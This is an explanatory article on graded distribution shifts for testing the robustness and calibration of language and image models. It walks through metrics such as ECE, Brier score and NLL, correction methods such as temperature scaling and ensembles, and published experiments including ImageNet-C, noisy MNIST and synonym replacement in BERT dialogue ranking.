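# Graded distribution shifts for testing the robustness of language models

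## What a graded distribution shift is and how reliability is measured

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is tested or used on. Language models, the programs behind translation services and chat assistants, learn statistical patterns from a large body of text. The standard guarantees about their performance hold only for new text of the same kind, but people also use them on other text. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, gives the example of a translation system trained mostly on news articles and then used to translate social media comments. The task is much the same for a person, but the slang and typing errors are new to the system.

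In a graded distribution shift, the experimenter builds a series of test sets, each further from the model's training text than the last. The experimenter then records where the model starts to fail and whether its confidence falls along with its accuracy.

### Changed inputs and changed answers

Write $x$ for an input, such as a film review, and $y$ for its correct answer, such as "positive". The training data follow some distribution $p(x, y)$, which splits into two factors:

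$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

The factor $p(x)$ describes how often each input occurs, and $p(y \mid x)$ describes which answer is correct for it. In *covariate shift*, only $p(x)$ changes. For example, reviews may get longer or sloppier, but a review that counted as positive before still does. In *concept shift*, the inputs stay the same and the correct answers change. Michel's example is abusive language detection, where a word such as "queer" can be an insult from one speaker and a neutral self-description from another. He also describes *sub-population shift*, in which the data come from several sources and only the proportions of those sources change.

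Graded experiments on text mostly aim at covariate shift so that the experimenter can keep scoring the model against the original answers. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) similarly distinguish shifted versions of a test set, where one of the model's possible answers is still correct, from completely different datasets, where none of them may be. When none is correct, accuracy is meaningless, and one can check only whether the model becomes less confident.

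### From two test sets to a series

Robustness studies usually compare a model's score on an in-domain test, which uses data like the training data, with its score on an out-of-domain test, which uses data from a clearly different source. Typical pairs in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* by Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) are news against fiction, and film reviews by experts against long reviews by lay people. If a model scores 92% on one test and 78% on the other, the 14-point drop can't be attributed to any one difference, because length, vocabulary and authorship all changed at once. Comparing only two tests also leaves the smaller shifts between them unmeasured. Researchers working on images raised this objection first. Lee, Park and Choi (2021) raised it for dialogue systems in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty under Distributional Shift on Dialogue Dataset*,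 arguing that a change of domain is an extreme case and that real conversations contain many milder shifts.

A graded shift takes one kind of change and varies its amount. The *degree* of a test set is its position in the series. For text, experimenters have produced degrees in these ways:

- replacing a growing share of the words;
- deleting more and more of the context, for example the earlier turns of a conversation;
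- adding increasing amounts of irrelevant text;
- introducing spelling errors at a rising rate;
- mixing two data sources in changing proportions;
- moving forward in time from the date of the training data.

Degrees only rank the test sets in a series. As Michel points out, there is no settled way to measure how far apart two sentences are in meaning, let alone two collections of sentences. A test set with 20% of its words replaced has twice as many replacements as one with 10%, but we can't say that it is twice as far from the training data. Two models tested on the same series can still be compared at every degree. But a claim that performance "collapses" between 20% and 30% depends partly on how the experimenter spaced the steps, and comparing the slopes of a spelling curve and a deletion curve means little.

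The first four methods edit existing items. Mixing and the passage of time bring in different items, which makes the results more realistic but harder to interpret. If a fixed model gets 90% right on source A and 60% on source B, it will get about 75% on an even mix of the two, and its accuracy at every other proportion will fall on the same straight line. Testing intermediate mixtures can therefore add information beyond the two endpoints only if the measure is not a plain average over items or the experimenter also mixes the training data.

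A model that is robust to artificially edited text may not be robust to natural variation. In *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), Wang, Wang and Yang cite work on images in which robustness to artificial changes brought little or no robustness to natural ones, and they consider the question underexplored for text.

### Measuring accuracy and confidence

*Accuracy* is the share of items that a model gets right. With $\hat{y}_i$ for the model's answer to item $i$ and $y_i$ for the correct one,

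$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Take a model that sorts 100 film reviews into positive and negative, gives its chosen answer a probability of 90% every time, and is right on 80 of them. Its accuracy is 0.80.

The model is also overconfident. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain it with 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which Lee and colleagues call the empirical calibration error. One sorts the $n$ predictions into $M$ groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion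 to group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

In the example all predictions fall into one group, so the ECE is $|0.80 - 0.90| = 0.10$.

A model can have a low ECE and still be useless. If half of the reviews are positive, a program that answers "positive, 50%" to every one has an ECE of zero but does not help its user tell positive reviews from negative ones. Ovadia and colleagues therefore report ECE alongside proper scoring rules, which a program cannot satisfy in this way. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) explain in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* that a model gets the best expected score under such a rule only by giving the true probabilities.

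The *Brier score* is one of these rules. It is the squared error between the predicted probabilities and the true answer, summed over the $K$ possible answers:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(p_k - \mathbf{1}(k = y)\bigr)^2$$

The Brier score is $(0.9 - 1)^2 + (0.1 - 0)^2 = 0.02$ for a review that the model gets right and $(0.9 - 0)^2 + (0.1 - 1)^2 = 1.62$ for one that it gets wrong. The average over 80 right and 20 wrong answers is 0.34. Ovadia and colleagues divide the sum by $K$, as do Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. Lee and colleagues evidently do not, since they report scores near 0.8 for a choice among ten candidates, where the divided score cannot exceed 0.2. Brier scores from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

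The *negative log-likelihood* (NLL) looks only at the probability that the model gave to the correct answer:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

In the example, the NLL is $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$ for a right answer and $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.30$ for a wrong one, and it averages 0.54. NLL is also a proper scoring rule, but it is very sensitive to rare, confident mistakes. If the probability of the correct answer drops from 1% to 0.01%, NLL doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, while the two-answer Brier score rises only from 1.96 to just under 2.

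Under a graded shift, an ideal model's confidence would fall exactly as fast as its accuracy. Its ECE would stay flat, but its Brier score and NLL would still rise. Harder items leave more uncertainty even for a perfectly calibrated model, so a rising Brier score alone is not evidence that calibration is getting worse.

### Three ways to get better confidence

The simplest correction is *temperature scaling*. A classifier first produces a raw score $z_k$ for each possible answer and then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by one number $T$ before the conversion:

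$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k / T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j / T}}$$

When $T$ is above 1, the probabilities move closer together and confidence falls. Practitioners choose the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on held-out data with known answers. Because $T$ is positive, the highest score stays the highest, so the answers and the accuracy do not change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear rescaling of the scores has this property. They also warn that if the model makes no mistakes on the held-out set, the fit pushes $T$ towards zero and the model towards complete certainty. A model can avoid mistakes by luck when the held-out set is small.

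In the review example, the two raw scores differ by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. A temperature of about 1.58 lowers the confidence from 90% to 80%, which closes the gap between confidence and accuracy. Now suppose that at a higher degree of shift the model gets only 60 of 100 reviews right, while its raw scores stay the same size.

| Test set and correction | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
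| Familiar text, no correction | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Familiar text, $T = 1.58$ | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Shifted text, no correction | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Shifted text, $T = 1.58$ | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Shifted text, $T$ fitted anew (5.42) | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.67 |

The old temperature still helps on the shifted text, but not enough, and finding the right one requires labelled examples of that text. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution, and a graded shift breaks that assumption by a known amount.

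In chat models, the temperature setting controls how varied the output is. It uses the same formula, but someone picks the number by hand. These models also have calibration problems. According to Mattei and Loureiro, language models are fairly well calibrated after their initial training on text, but fine-tuning by reinforcement learning and reasoning step by step before answering both make their calibration worse.

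A *deep ensemble* averages the predicted probabilities of several copies of a model, which start from different random settings and learn from the same data in different random orders. If five copies give "positive" probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.10, the ensemble answers "positive" with a probability of 0.70. Disagreement therefore lowers the confidence without a correction fitted to a particular dataset. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five copies as a default. An ensemble can change the answers as well as the confidence, and it requires several training runs.

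*Test-time dropout* needs less computation. During training, dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Normally all units stay on after training. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) propose leaving the trained model unchanged but continuing the random switching during testing, running the same input through the network several times and averaging the results. They derive the method as an approximation to Bayesian inference, in which the spread of the results expresses the model's uncertainty about its own parameters. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubt this Bayesian interpretation when the dropout rate has not been tuned to the training data, since any sensible Bayesian estimate has to depend on those data. They think dropout is more plausibly seen as an ensemble whose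 members share parameters.

### Building a series that isolates a cause

A falling curve is easy to produce and misread. For example, a series might start with the ten-word review "The film was slow but the ending moved me deeply", whose correct answer is "positive", and replace 10%, 20% and then 30% of its words with synonyms.

Every degree of shift should contain the same reviews, which is called a *paired design*. Otherwise, accuracy can rise even though the model has become worse on every kind of review. Suppose a test set has 100 short reviews, on which the model scores 90%, and 100 long ones, on which it scores 60%, for a total of 75%. At a higher degree, the edits lower accuracy by 10 points on both kinds, but only the short reviews contain enough replaceable words to be included, so the total rises to 80%. This can happen in practice, since the word-replacement series of Lee and colleagues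 has 5,481 items at 5% and only 2,787 at 50%. Pairing also lets the experimenter count *prediction flips*, which are single items on which the model goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Accuracy alone doesn't show these flips when they cancel out, so it can stay at 80% even if ten items flip in each direction.

The edits should also be *nested*, meaning that each higher degree keeps all edits of the lower one and adds more. If the 10% version replaces "film", the 20% version should replace "film" and "ending". With a fresh random draw at each degree, the 10% version might replace "moved", which expresses the verdict, and the 20% version only "film" and "ending", so the 20% version would be easier. Such reversals average out over thousands of reviews, but for a single review they make it impossible to tell which added edit caused the wrong prediction.

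Pairing and nesting do not establish why accuracy falls. If it falls when "ending" becomes "denouement", the word may be too rare for the model, or any replacement may make the sentence read worse. A *control condition* is a matched test set that makes the same kind of change without the suspected cause. Here it would replace the same words with common synonyms, such as "finish". Only the gap between the two accuracy curves is evidence about rare words. Deletion also needs a control, because removing a conversation's opening turns makes it both shorter and less informative. Testing on conversations that were short to begin with can help measure the effect of length alone.

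All of this assumes that the original answer is still correct after the edit. A thesaurus lists "relocated" as a synonym of "moved", but "the ending relocated me deeply" no longer clearly praises anything. Wang and colleagues cite a study of existing text-editing techniques in which a significant portion of the edited items had lost their original answer or left human raters in strong disagreement. The problem grows with the degree of the shift. If each replacement independently has a 3% chance of spoiling an item, one replacement spoils 3% of the items and ten spoil 26%. A model without any weakness could then lose up to 26 points of accuracy. To account for this, testers can have people answer a sample of items at every degree and compare the model's curve with theirs. Deleted context needs particular care, because once the turn with the needed fact is gone, nobody can infer the answer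 and the model's confidence should fall.

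## Image experiments that made the case for testing many degrees

Graded testing and the main argument for it both come from image recognition. Images suit this method because a programmer can increase noise or blur in small steps while the picture still shows the same object.

### Five severities and one average

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) corrupted the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs that a program has to sort into 1,000 categories. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, including camera noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity each. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-C, contains 75 corrupted versions of each photograph, so a network's accuracy can be compared across corruptions and severities on the same photographs. Networks should be trained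 only on clean photographs, so that the corruptions are new to them in the test.

For a network $f$ and a corruption $c$, Hendrycks and Dietterich measure the error rate $E_{s,c}^f$ at each severity $s$. They add up the five error rates and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network that serves as a yardstick:

$$\text{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

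The division makes easy and hard corruptions comparable. AlexNet gets 88.6% of the images wrong on average under Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel at random, but 56.5% under altered brightness. A network's *mean corruption error* is the mean of its 15 values.

ResNet-50, a newer network, has a mean corruption error of 76.7%, against 100% for AlexNet by definition. But ResNet-50 also has a lower error on clean photographs, 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore compute a relative version, subtracting the clean error from every term before dividing, and ResNet-50's score becomes 105.0%. Under Gaussian noise, its error rises by about 47 points, from 23.9% to 71%, while AlexNet's rises by 45 points. They conclude that robustness had barely changed between the two networks. The relative measure somewhat penalizes networks with low clean error, because their error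 can rise further, by up to 76.1 points for ResNet-50 and 56.5 for AlexNet. Still, ResNeXt-50 has nearly the same clean error as ResNet-50 (22.9%) but a relative score of 88.6%, a difference that a clean test alone would have missed.

Averaging a network's error rates over the five severity levels hides how quickly its errors increase as the noise gets heavier. A network with error rates of 40%, 55%, 70%, 90% and 100% has an average of 71%, and so does one with 65%, 68%, 71%, 74% and 77%. Yet the first is much more useful in light noise and the second in heavy noise.

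Hendrycks and Dietterich also built short sequences in which an image changes slightly at each step, and counted how often the network's prediction changed from one frame to the next. When the object gradually changed size, ResNet-18's prediction changed in 15.6% of these steps, so a prediction can flip back and forth even when the image hardly changes.

Researchers still use the five levels. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports tests at all five. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer the internal representations of image models, omits level 5 because the damage often hides the object. A wrong answer at that level may not reflect a weakness in the network. In the benchmark's level-by-level results for CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and their captions, accuracy visibly drops from level 3 under Gaussian noise, but only from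 level 4 under shot noise, the graininess of pictures taken in poor light.

### Confidence plotted against intensity

Ovadia and colleagues measured confidence as well as accuracy. They applied 16 kinds of corruption, each at five intensities, to images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. They plotted each intensity separately, showing how accuracy and ECE varied over the 16 kinds. They had trained the networks and fitted the temperatures on clean images only.

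Accuracy and calibration both got worse for every method as the intensity rose. The methods had similarly low ECEs under light corruption, but under heavier corruption the ECE of temperature scaling rose sharply, while that of ensembles of ten networks rose least. The table gives the ECE over all the corrupted versions of each test set; a quarter of the versions have an ECE above the upper quartile.

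| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Test-time dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling is much better than no correction in every column. On CIFAR-10 it beats the ensemble at the lower quartile, by 0.022 to 0.031. Someone who had tested only on mild corruptions could reasonably have chosen it, since it takes almost no extra computation, but their model would have been badly overconfident on severe corruptions.

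An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many parameters as one network, so its advantage might come from size alone. As a control, Ovadia and colleagues trained single networks with twice as many filters, the pattern detectors in each layer. Under medium and strong corruption, these larger networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated than the original ones. An ensemble of five networks achieved most of the gain.

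Their experiment on advertising data is closer to text. The task was to predict whether someone would click on an advertisement, partly from 26 categorical entries, and they replaced a rising share of those entries with random new tokens. Temperature scaling made calibration worse, with a median ECE of 0.113 against 0.097 without it. Ensembles had the best Brier scores at most replacement rates, but dropout did better above 60%. On ECE the ensembles were no better than a single uncorrected network (0.100 against 0.097), so their advantage depends on the measure as well as the degree of shift. The paper's formula divides the Brier score by the number of classes, but the scores in its tables were evidently not divided, since the median for ImageNet is 0.733.

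Ovadia and colleagues also tested text, but did not vary the degree of shift. They trained a classifier on ten discussion topics, then compared its uncertainty on those topics, on ten others and on sentences from an unrelated collection. Temperature scaling hardly raised its uncertainty on the unfamiliar topics. Lee and colleagues later compared these methods on dialogue under graded shifts.

### What two test points leave open

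*Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2023) makes the general argument for testing intermediate degrees. Li and colleagues point out that most benchmarks cover many kinds of shift but test each at a roughly fixed degree. Two models can both score 99% on familiar data and 80% on shifted data, yet behave quite differently at other degrees of shift. One may lose accuracy steadily as the shift grows, while the other may stay at 99% until just before the tested degree and collapse just beyond it. Li and colleagues see a similar problem in scores that average over several severities, as in ImageNet-C.

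To find out whether real networks differ in this way, they added Gaussian noise to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and values the noise pushes outside that range are set to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. The standard deviation of the noise rises in steps of 0.08, from 0.08 at level 1 to 0.80 at level 10. The clean set and the ten noisy versions make eleven test sets of the same 10,000 digits. The networks trained only on clean digits and on level 1.

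Standard training, called *empirical risk minimisation*, adjusts a network to minimise its average error on the training data. Li and colleagues compared it with more than 20 *domain generalisation* algorithms, which are meant to use differences between training sets to find features that still work on new data. They trained 20 models per algorithm with different random starts and settings, chose the three most accurate at level 4, and tested those three at levels 5 and 6. The table shows some of the average accuracies, in per cent.

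| Network | Training algorithm | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Empirical risk minimisation | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 |
| Small network | CAD | 94.1 | 78.7 | 58.6 |
| Small network | Mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Empirical risk minimisation | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Spectral decoupling | 97.8 | 92.4 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-50 | VREx | 64.6 | 32.1 | 17.4 |

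The small network has four layers and about 0.37 million parameters, while ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters. With ordinary training, the small network loses 30 points in one step. CAD beats Mixup by one point at level 4 but trails it by more than ten at level 6. For ResNet-50, ordinary training and spectral decoupling are nearly tied at level 4 and 22 points apart at level 6. The size of that gap is uncertain because the three ordinarily trained models vary widely at level 6, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points. VREx does badly on ResNet-50 but reaches 90.1% at level 4 on the small network, so the ranking of the algorithms depends on the network even at a single degree.

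Li and colleagues describe level 5 as only slightly noisier than level 4, although the standard deviation rises by a quarter, from 0.32 to 0.40. They also report that the best models at a mild level are often much worse at stronger levels than other models in the pool. Some gap is inevitable, because the models picked for their level 5 scores can't do worse at level 5 than the models picked at level 4. The evidence is therefore the size of the gap and reversals such as the one between CAD and Mixup.

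To explain the sudden falls, Li and colleagues used GradCAM, a technique that marks the parts of an image that contributed most to an answer. In a few random examples, the ordinary network relied on small local details, while the CAD network relied more on the overall shape of the digit. Both kinds of feature identify a clean digit, but noise destroys the local details first. This would explain why a network keeps its accuracy while the features it relies on survive, then loses it quickly once they are gone. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only those few examples from two models.

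Their full results also contain an almost exact case of the two-point problem. Among models chosen for their accuracy on clean digits, ordinary training scores 99.4% on the clean set and 10.1% at level 10. One of the other algorithms, a variant of CausIRL, scores 99.5% and 11.3%. The two would look nearly equal on a benchmark with only these two test sets, but at level 4 ordinary training scores 48.4% and the CausIRL variant scores 78.7%.

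This case depends on a second test set so noisy that both models are close to guessing among ten digits. If accuracy only falls as the degree rises, a model that scores 98% at one degree and 92% at a higher one can't drop below 92% in between. These scores don't limit how far accuracy can fall beyond the higher degree. The argument for testing many degrees is therefore strongest when the two test sets are far apart, or when people will use the model on data more unusual than anything in the tests.

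### Training on strong shifts and testing CLIP

Li and colleagues tested whether training on the strongest shift also protects a model against all the milder ones. They added one strongly shifted set to the clean training data, and the outcome depended on the kind of shift. With noisy digits, models trained on clean and very noisy images also did well at the noise levels in between.

When digits were rotated in steps of 10 degrees, up to 80, models trained on upright and strongly rotated digits were not reliably robust to smaller rotations. At the mildest rotations, they could do worse than models trained only on upright digits. This is plausibly because learning to recognise a digit on its side doesn't teach a network to recognise a tilted one, whereas a network that can ignore heavy noise can also ignore light noise.

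A third series darkened CIFAR-10 pictures and added the grain of low-light photographs. Adding level 5 pictures to the training data improved accuracy at the milder levels, but adding level 10 pictures instead made it significantly worse at those levels and even on clean pictures. In such cases accuracy need not fall steadily as the degree of shift increases, so the accuracies at two tested degrees no longer limit what the accuracy can be between them.

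Training on much more data did not remove the problem either. Li and colleagues tested versions of CLIP and networks trained on ImageNet using *linear probing*, which leaves the network unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on its internal features. On clean digits, the ResNet-50 version of CLIP scored 98.1%, about as well as a network trained on the digits from scratch. At noise level 1, it fell to 55.4%, and its gap to the network trained from scratch grew by more than 40 points. The ViT-B/32 version, which has a different architecture, fell less, from 98.8% on clean digits to 89.7% at level 1 and 71.2% at level 2.

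Li and colleagues suspect that noise of this kind is very rare in CLIP's training data. Two other results fit this explanation. Rotation, which is more common in photographs, hurt the pre-trained models only slightly more than the others at mild degrees, and at strong degrees the pre-trained models did much better. When the classifier on top of the ResNet-50 version was fitted on digits with level 1 noise as well as clean digits, its accuracy at level 2 rose from 35.9% to 86.3%. So CLIP's features contained enough information to classify most of the noisy digits, but the classifier fitted only on clean digits did not use it.

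However, the comparison with networks trained from scratch doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training, because those networks could adjust all their parameters to the digits, while CLIP's features stayed fixed. The comparison on photographs of 15 bird species has a similar problem. The ImageNet version of ViT-B/32 led CLIP by 4 points on clean pictures, by 23 at noise level 5 and by 34 at level 10. But these species are among the 1,000 ImageNet categories, so the ImageNet model had already learned to tell them apart. The widening gap therefore doesn't show that CLIP's training produced less robust features in general.

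### How much carries over to text

All these experiments test image classifiers. Li and colleagues write that they believe their conclusions hold for more general problems, but they don't test any others. Their point that two measurements can't determine a curve applies to language models without further testing, because it holds whether the horizontal axis shows noise or misspelt words. Language models would have to be tested to find out whether their curves also have sharp breaks and cross, and the image results are only a reason to run those tests.

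Even among images, results don't always carry over from one dataset to another. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), a forerunner of the ImageNet-C paper, reports that corruption tests on 32-by-32-pixel pictures do not predict robustness on larger ones. CIFAR-10 pictures are this size, and the original MNIST digits are smaller. Ovadia and colleagues found that methods ranked differently on MNIST than on their other datasets. One method, which learns a probability distribution for every parameter instead of a single value, was the least accurate on clean digits and by far the best under strong shifts, but the team struggled to make it work on larger tasks. The large falls in Li and colleagues' digit experiments are therefore weak evidence of how large such falls would be elsewhere. Their bird photographs are a better guide, and accuracy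 on those mostly declined more gradually.

Text also can't be changed as gradually as images. Noise changes every pixel in an image slightly, and a programmer can make the steps as small as desired. The smallest possible edit to a sentence is one character or one word, and it may leave the meaning untouched or reverse it. For example, removing "not" from a film review changes only one word, but it also changes the correct answer.

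### Severity levels for sentences

Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift*, carried the severity levels over to text. They studied 12 models that work with pictures and words together, for instance by finding the right caption for a photograph. They corrupted the pictures in the style of ImageNet-C and also designed 16 ways of altering the text:

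- six character edits, such as keyboard typos, swapped letters and the mistakes of scanning software;
- five word edits, such as synonyms, deletions and inserted punctuation;
- five sentence edits, such as a more formal style, the passive voice, or translation into another language and back.

The character and word edits have five levels each, but the sentence edits have only one, since a sentence is either in the passive or not. This gives 60 altered versions of the text. Qiu and colleagues measure the damage as the share of its original score that a model loses, $(s_c - s_p)/s_c$, where $s_c$ is the score on clean text and $s_p$ is the score on altered text. A fall from 80 to 60 is therefore a loss of 25%.

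In the caption-matching task, all models performed worse. Among the text edits, character changes lowered performance the most, especially keyboard typos and replaced letters, while inserted punctuation and a formal style lowered it the least. Corrupting the pictures lowered performance more than altering the text. The main results average over the levels, so, like the ImageNet-C score, they don't show how performance changes from one level to the next. The ranking of the edits also depends on how much each level changes the text.

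To preserve meaning, Qiu and colleagues added a filter that image corruptions had not needed. A separate language model rates how similar the altered sentence is to the original. If the rating falls below a threshold, the program tries new random edits, up to 100 times, and drops the sentence from the test if none passes. A high rating does not guarantee closeness in meaning, as they say it does, because the model may misjudge misspelt text.

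The filter is also likely to make level 5 gentler than its definition suggests, because many random edits at high levels will fail and those that pass will tend to be the mildest. Sentences that can't pass at level 5 may still pass at level 1, so the levels will no longer contain the same items unless the experimenters remove those sentences from every level.

Similar wording also doesn't ensure that a caption still fits its picture. In one of Qiu and colleagues' examples, word insertion turns "An orange metal bowl strainer filled with apples" into "An old orange metal bowl strainer filled with apples". The two sentences are close in meaning, but if the strainer in the photograph looks new, a model that ranks the altered caption lower has not made a mistake.

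## Replacing words with unfamiliar synonyms in dialogue

In a series called *Unknown Word*, Lee and colleagues replaced words in a dialogue with synonyms that did not occur in the model's training dialogues. They raised the share of replaced words from 5% to 50% in steps of five percentage points and measured accuracy, Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE) at each step. In a second series, they deleted the opening turns of a conversation.

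The synonym test was meant to go beyond tests that compare one whole domain with another. In *On the Calibration and Uncertainty of Neural Learning to Rank Models*, Penha and Hauff (2021) trained models to pick the right reply in one online community and then tested them in another. A model trained on chats about the Ubuntu operating system chose the right reply out of ten 83.4% of the time on other Ubuntu chats, but only 34.9% of the time on conversations from a group of question-and-answer sites and 30.6% on a Microsoft support forum. Averaged over all pairs of communities, the calibration error was 4.6 times as high as without a change of community. Topic, vocabulary and style all changed at once in these tests, and there were no test sets with intermediate degrees of change. Penha and Hauff also tested a second kind of shift, selecting the wrong candidate replies by a different method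 than in training, but they did not grade that shift either.

### Choosing one reply out of ten

Both studies use *response ranking*. The model receives the start of a conversation and ten candidate replies, and scores each reply. It is right if the reply that actually followed gets the highest score, so guessing succeeds 10% of the time. Lee and colleagues drew the nine wrong candidates at random from the test set. Most come from conversations on other topics, so a model can often rule them out by topic alone. A few, such as a plain "Thank you", may fit as well as the real reply, but choosing one still counts as a mistake.

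The conversations come from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday English dialogues from websites for language learners. It has 11,118 dialogues for training and 1,000 each for validation and testing. Every turn after the first serves once as the correct reply, with the turns before it as context, so the 1,000 test dialogues produce 6,639 items. Items from the same dialogue share much of their context, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated items would.

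The model is BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which, at 110 million parameters, is tiny by current standards. It had already learned from a large body of general text. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned it, that is, trained it further, with one pass through the DailyDialog training set. They compared four versions:

- the plain model;
- the plain model with a temperature fitted on the validation dialogues;
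- the plain model with dropout left on during testing, averaged over five runs;
- an ensemble of five models fine-tuned with different random seeds.

Penha and Hauff had tested dropout and ensembles but not temperature scaling. On average, their ensembles had a calibration error 14% lower than the plain model's, but the error rose in three of fifteen combinations of training and test data. Their ECE values are not comparable with those of Lee and colleagues, because Penha and Hauff judged each candidate separately as relevant or irrelevant, on a balanced mix of the two.

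### How the method picks a replacement

The procedure edits only the conversation and leaves the ten candidate replies as they are. It works as follows:

1. Fix the replacement ratio, for example 20% of all words in the context.
2. Choose that number of target words. Each word also has an importance, which is the attention weight that the fine-tuned BERT gives it, roughly how strongly the network draws on that word when it processes the context.
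3. Look up each target in WordNet, a database that sorts English words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for every sense of a word.
4. Discard synonyms of numbers, synonyms with several parts such as "computing-machine", and all synonyms that occur in the DailyDialog training set.
5. From the rest, take the synonym with the largest edit distance from the target, meaning the number of letters one has to insert, delete or change to turn one word into the other. If no synonym is left, try another target word.

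Lee and colleagues say the several-part rule excludes synonyms of "two or more syllables", but they can't mean this literally, because their own illustration uses "straightaway" as a replacement.

The invented line "I am looking for a cheap car for my son" has ten words, so a ratio of 20% means replacing two of them, such as "cheap" and "car". The WordNet entry in Infoplease's *Synonyms of cheap* lists four senses: low in price, tastelessly showy, of poor quality, and stingy. "Inexpensive" has the right sense and is nine edits away from "cheap". "Meretricious" has the showy sense and is eleven edits away, so it would replace "cheap" even if both synonyms are missing from the training dialogues.

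For "car", Open English Wordnet, a successor to the original database, lists "auto", "automobile", "machine" and "motorcar" for the road vehicle, "railcar" for the railway carriage, and "gondola" for the cabin under an airship. If the training dialogues contain "auto", "automobile" and "machine", the procedure selects "gondola", which is seven edits from "car", over "motorcar" (five) and "railcar" (four). The shifted line then reads "I am looking for a meretricious gondola for my son".

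The published illustration has the same problem. It turns "You have been here for how long?" into "You have comprised hither for how long?", and the answer "Four months now" into "Four months straightaway". Each replacement is a synonym for some sense of the original word, but not the sense the speaker meant. The edit-distance rule avoids near-copies such as "grey" for "gray", but also favours long words and doesn't take sense into account.

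### Accuracy and calibration from 5% to 50%

Accuracy fell at every step, and the plain model's ECE rose at almost every step. Temperature scaling doesn't change the plain model's accuracy, so the table lists only ECE for the scaled model.

| Words replaced | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, ensemble | ECE, plain | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.895 | 0.911 | 0.035 | 0.009 | 0.018 |
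| 10% | 0.859 | 0.886 | 0.041 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| 20% | 0.790 | 0.835 | 0.072 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| 30% | 0.688 | 0.740 | 0.115 | 0.039 | 0.051 |
| 40% | 0.544 | 0.605 | 0.198 | 0.111 | 0.112 |
| 50% | 0.441 | 0.487 | 0.259 | 0.156 | 0.183 |

The decline starts slowly. The plain model loses 6 points by the time 15% of the words are replaced, then another 29 points between 15% and 40%. A straight line between its scores on the clean test and the 50% test would give 0.713 at 20%, 8 points below its actual score. Someone who estimated the effect of mild shifts from those two tests alone would therefore overestimate the damage.

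Confidence also falls, but only about half as fast as accuracy. If the plain model's calibration errors are all overconfidence, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 93% on clean text and 70% at the highest degree. That is a drop of 23 points, compared with 45 for accuracy. This overconfidence worsens the Brier score. At 50% replacement, the plain model finds the right reply more than four times as often as chance, but its Brier score is 0.796, not much better than the 0.90 it would get by giving each of the ten candidates a probability of 10%. Temperature scaling lowers the score to 0.737 without changing the model's answers.

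Lee and colleagues conclude that ensembles seem to do best overall across the metrics and that temperature scaling could be an efficient alternative. The tables support this for accuracy and Brier score, where the ensemble leads at every degree. Its accuracy lead over the plain model grows from 1.6 points on clean text to 6.1 points at 40%, then shrinks. The ensemble's Brier score at 50% is 0.699.

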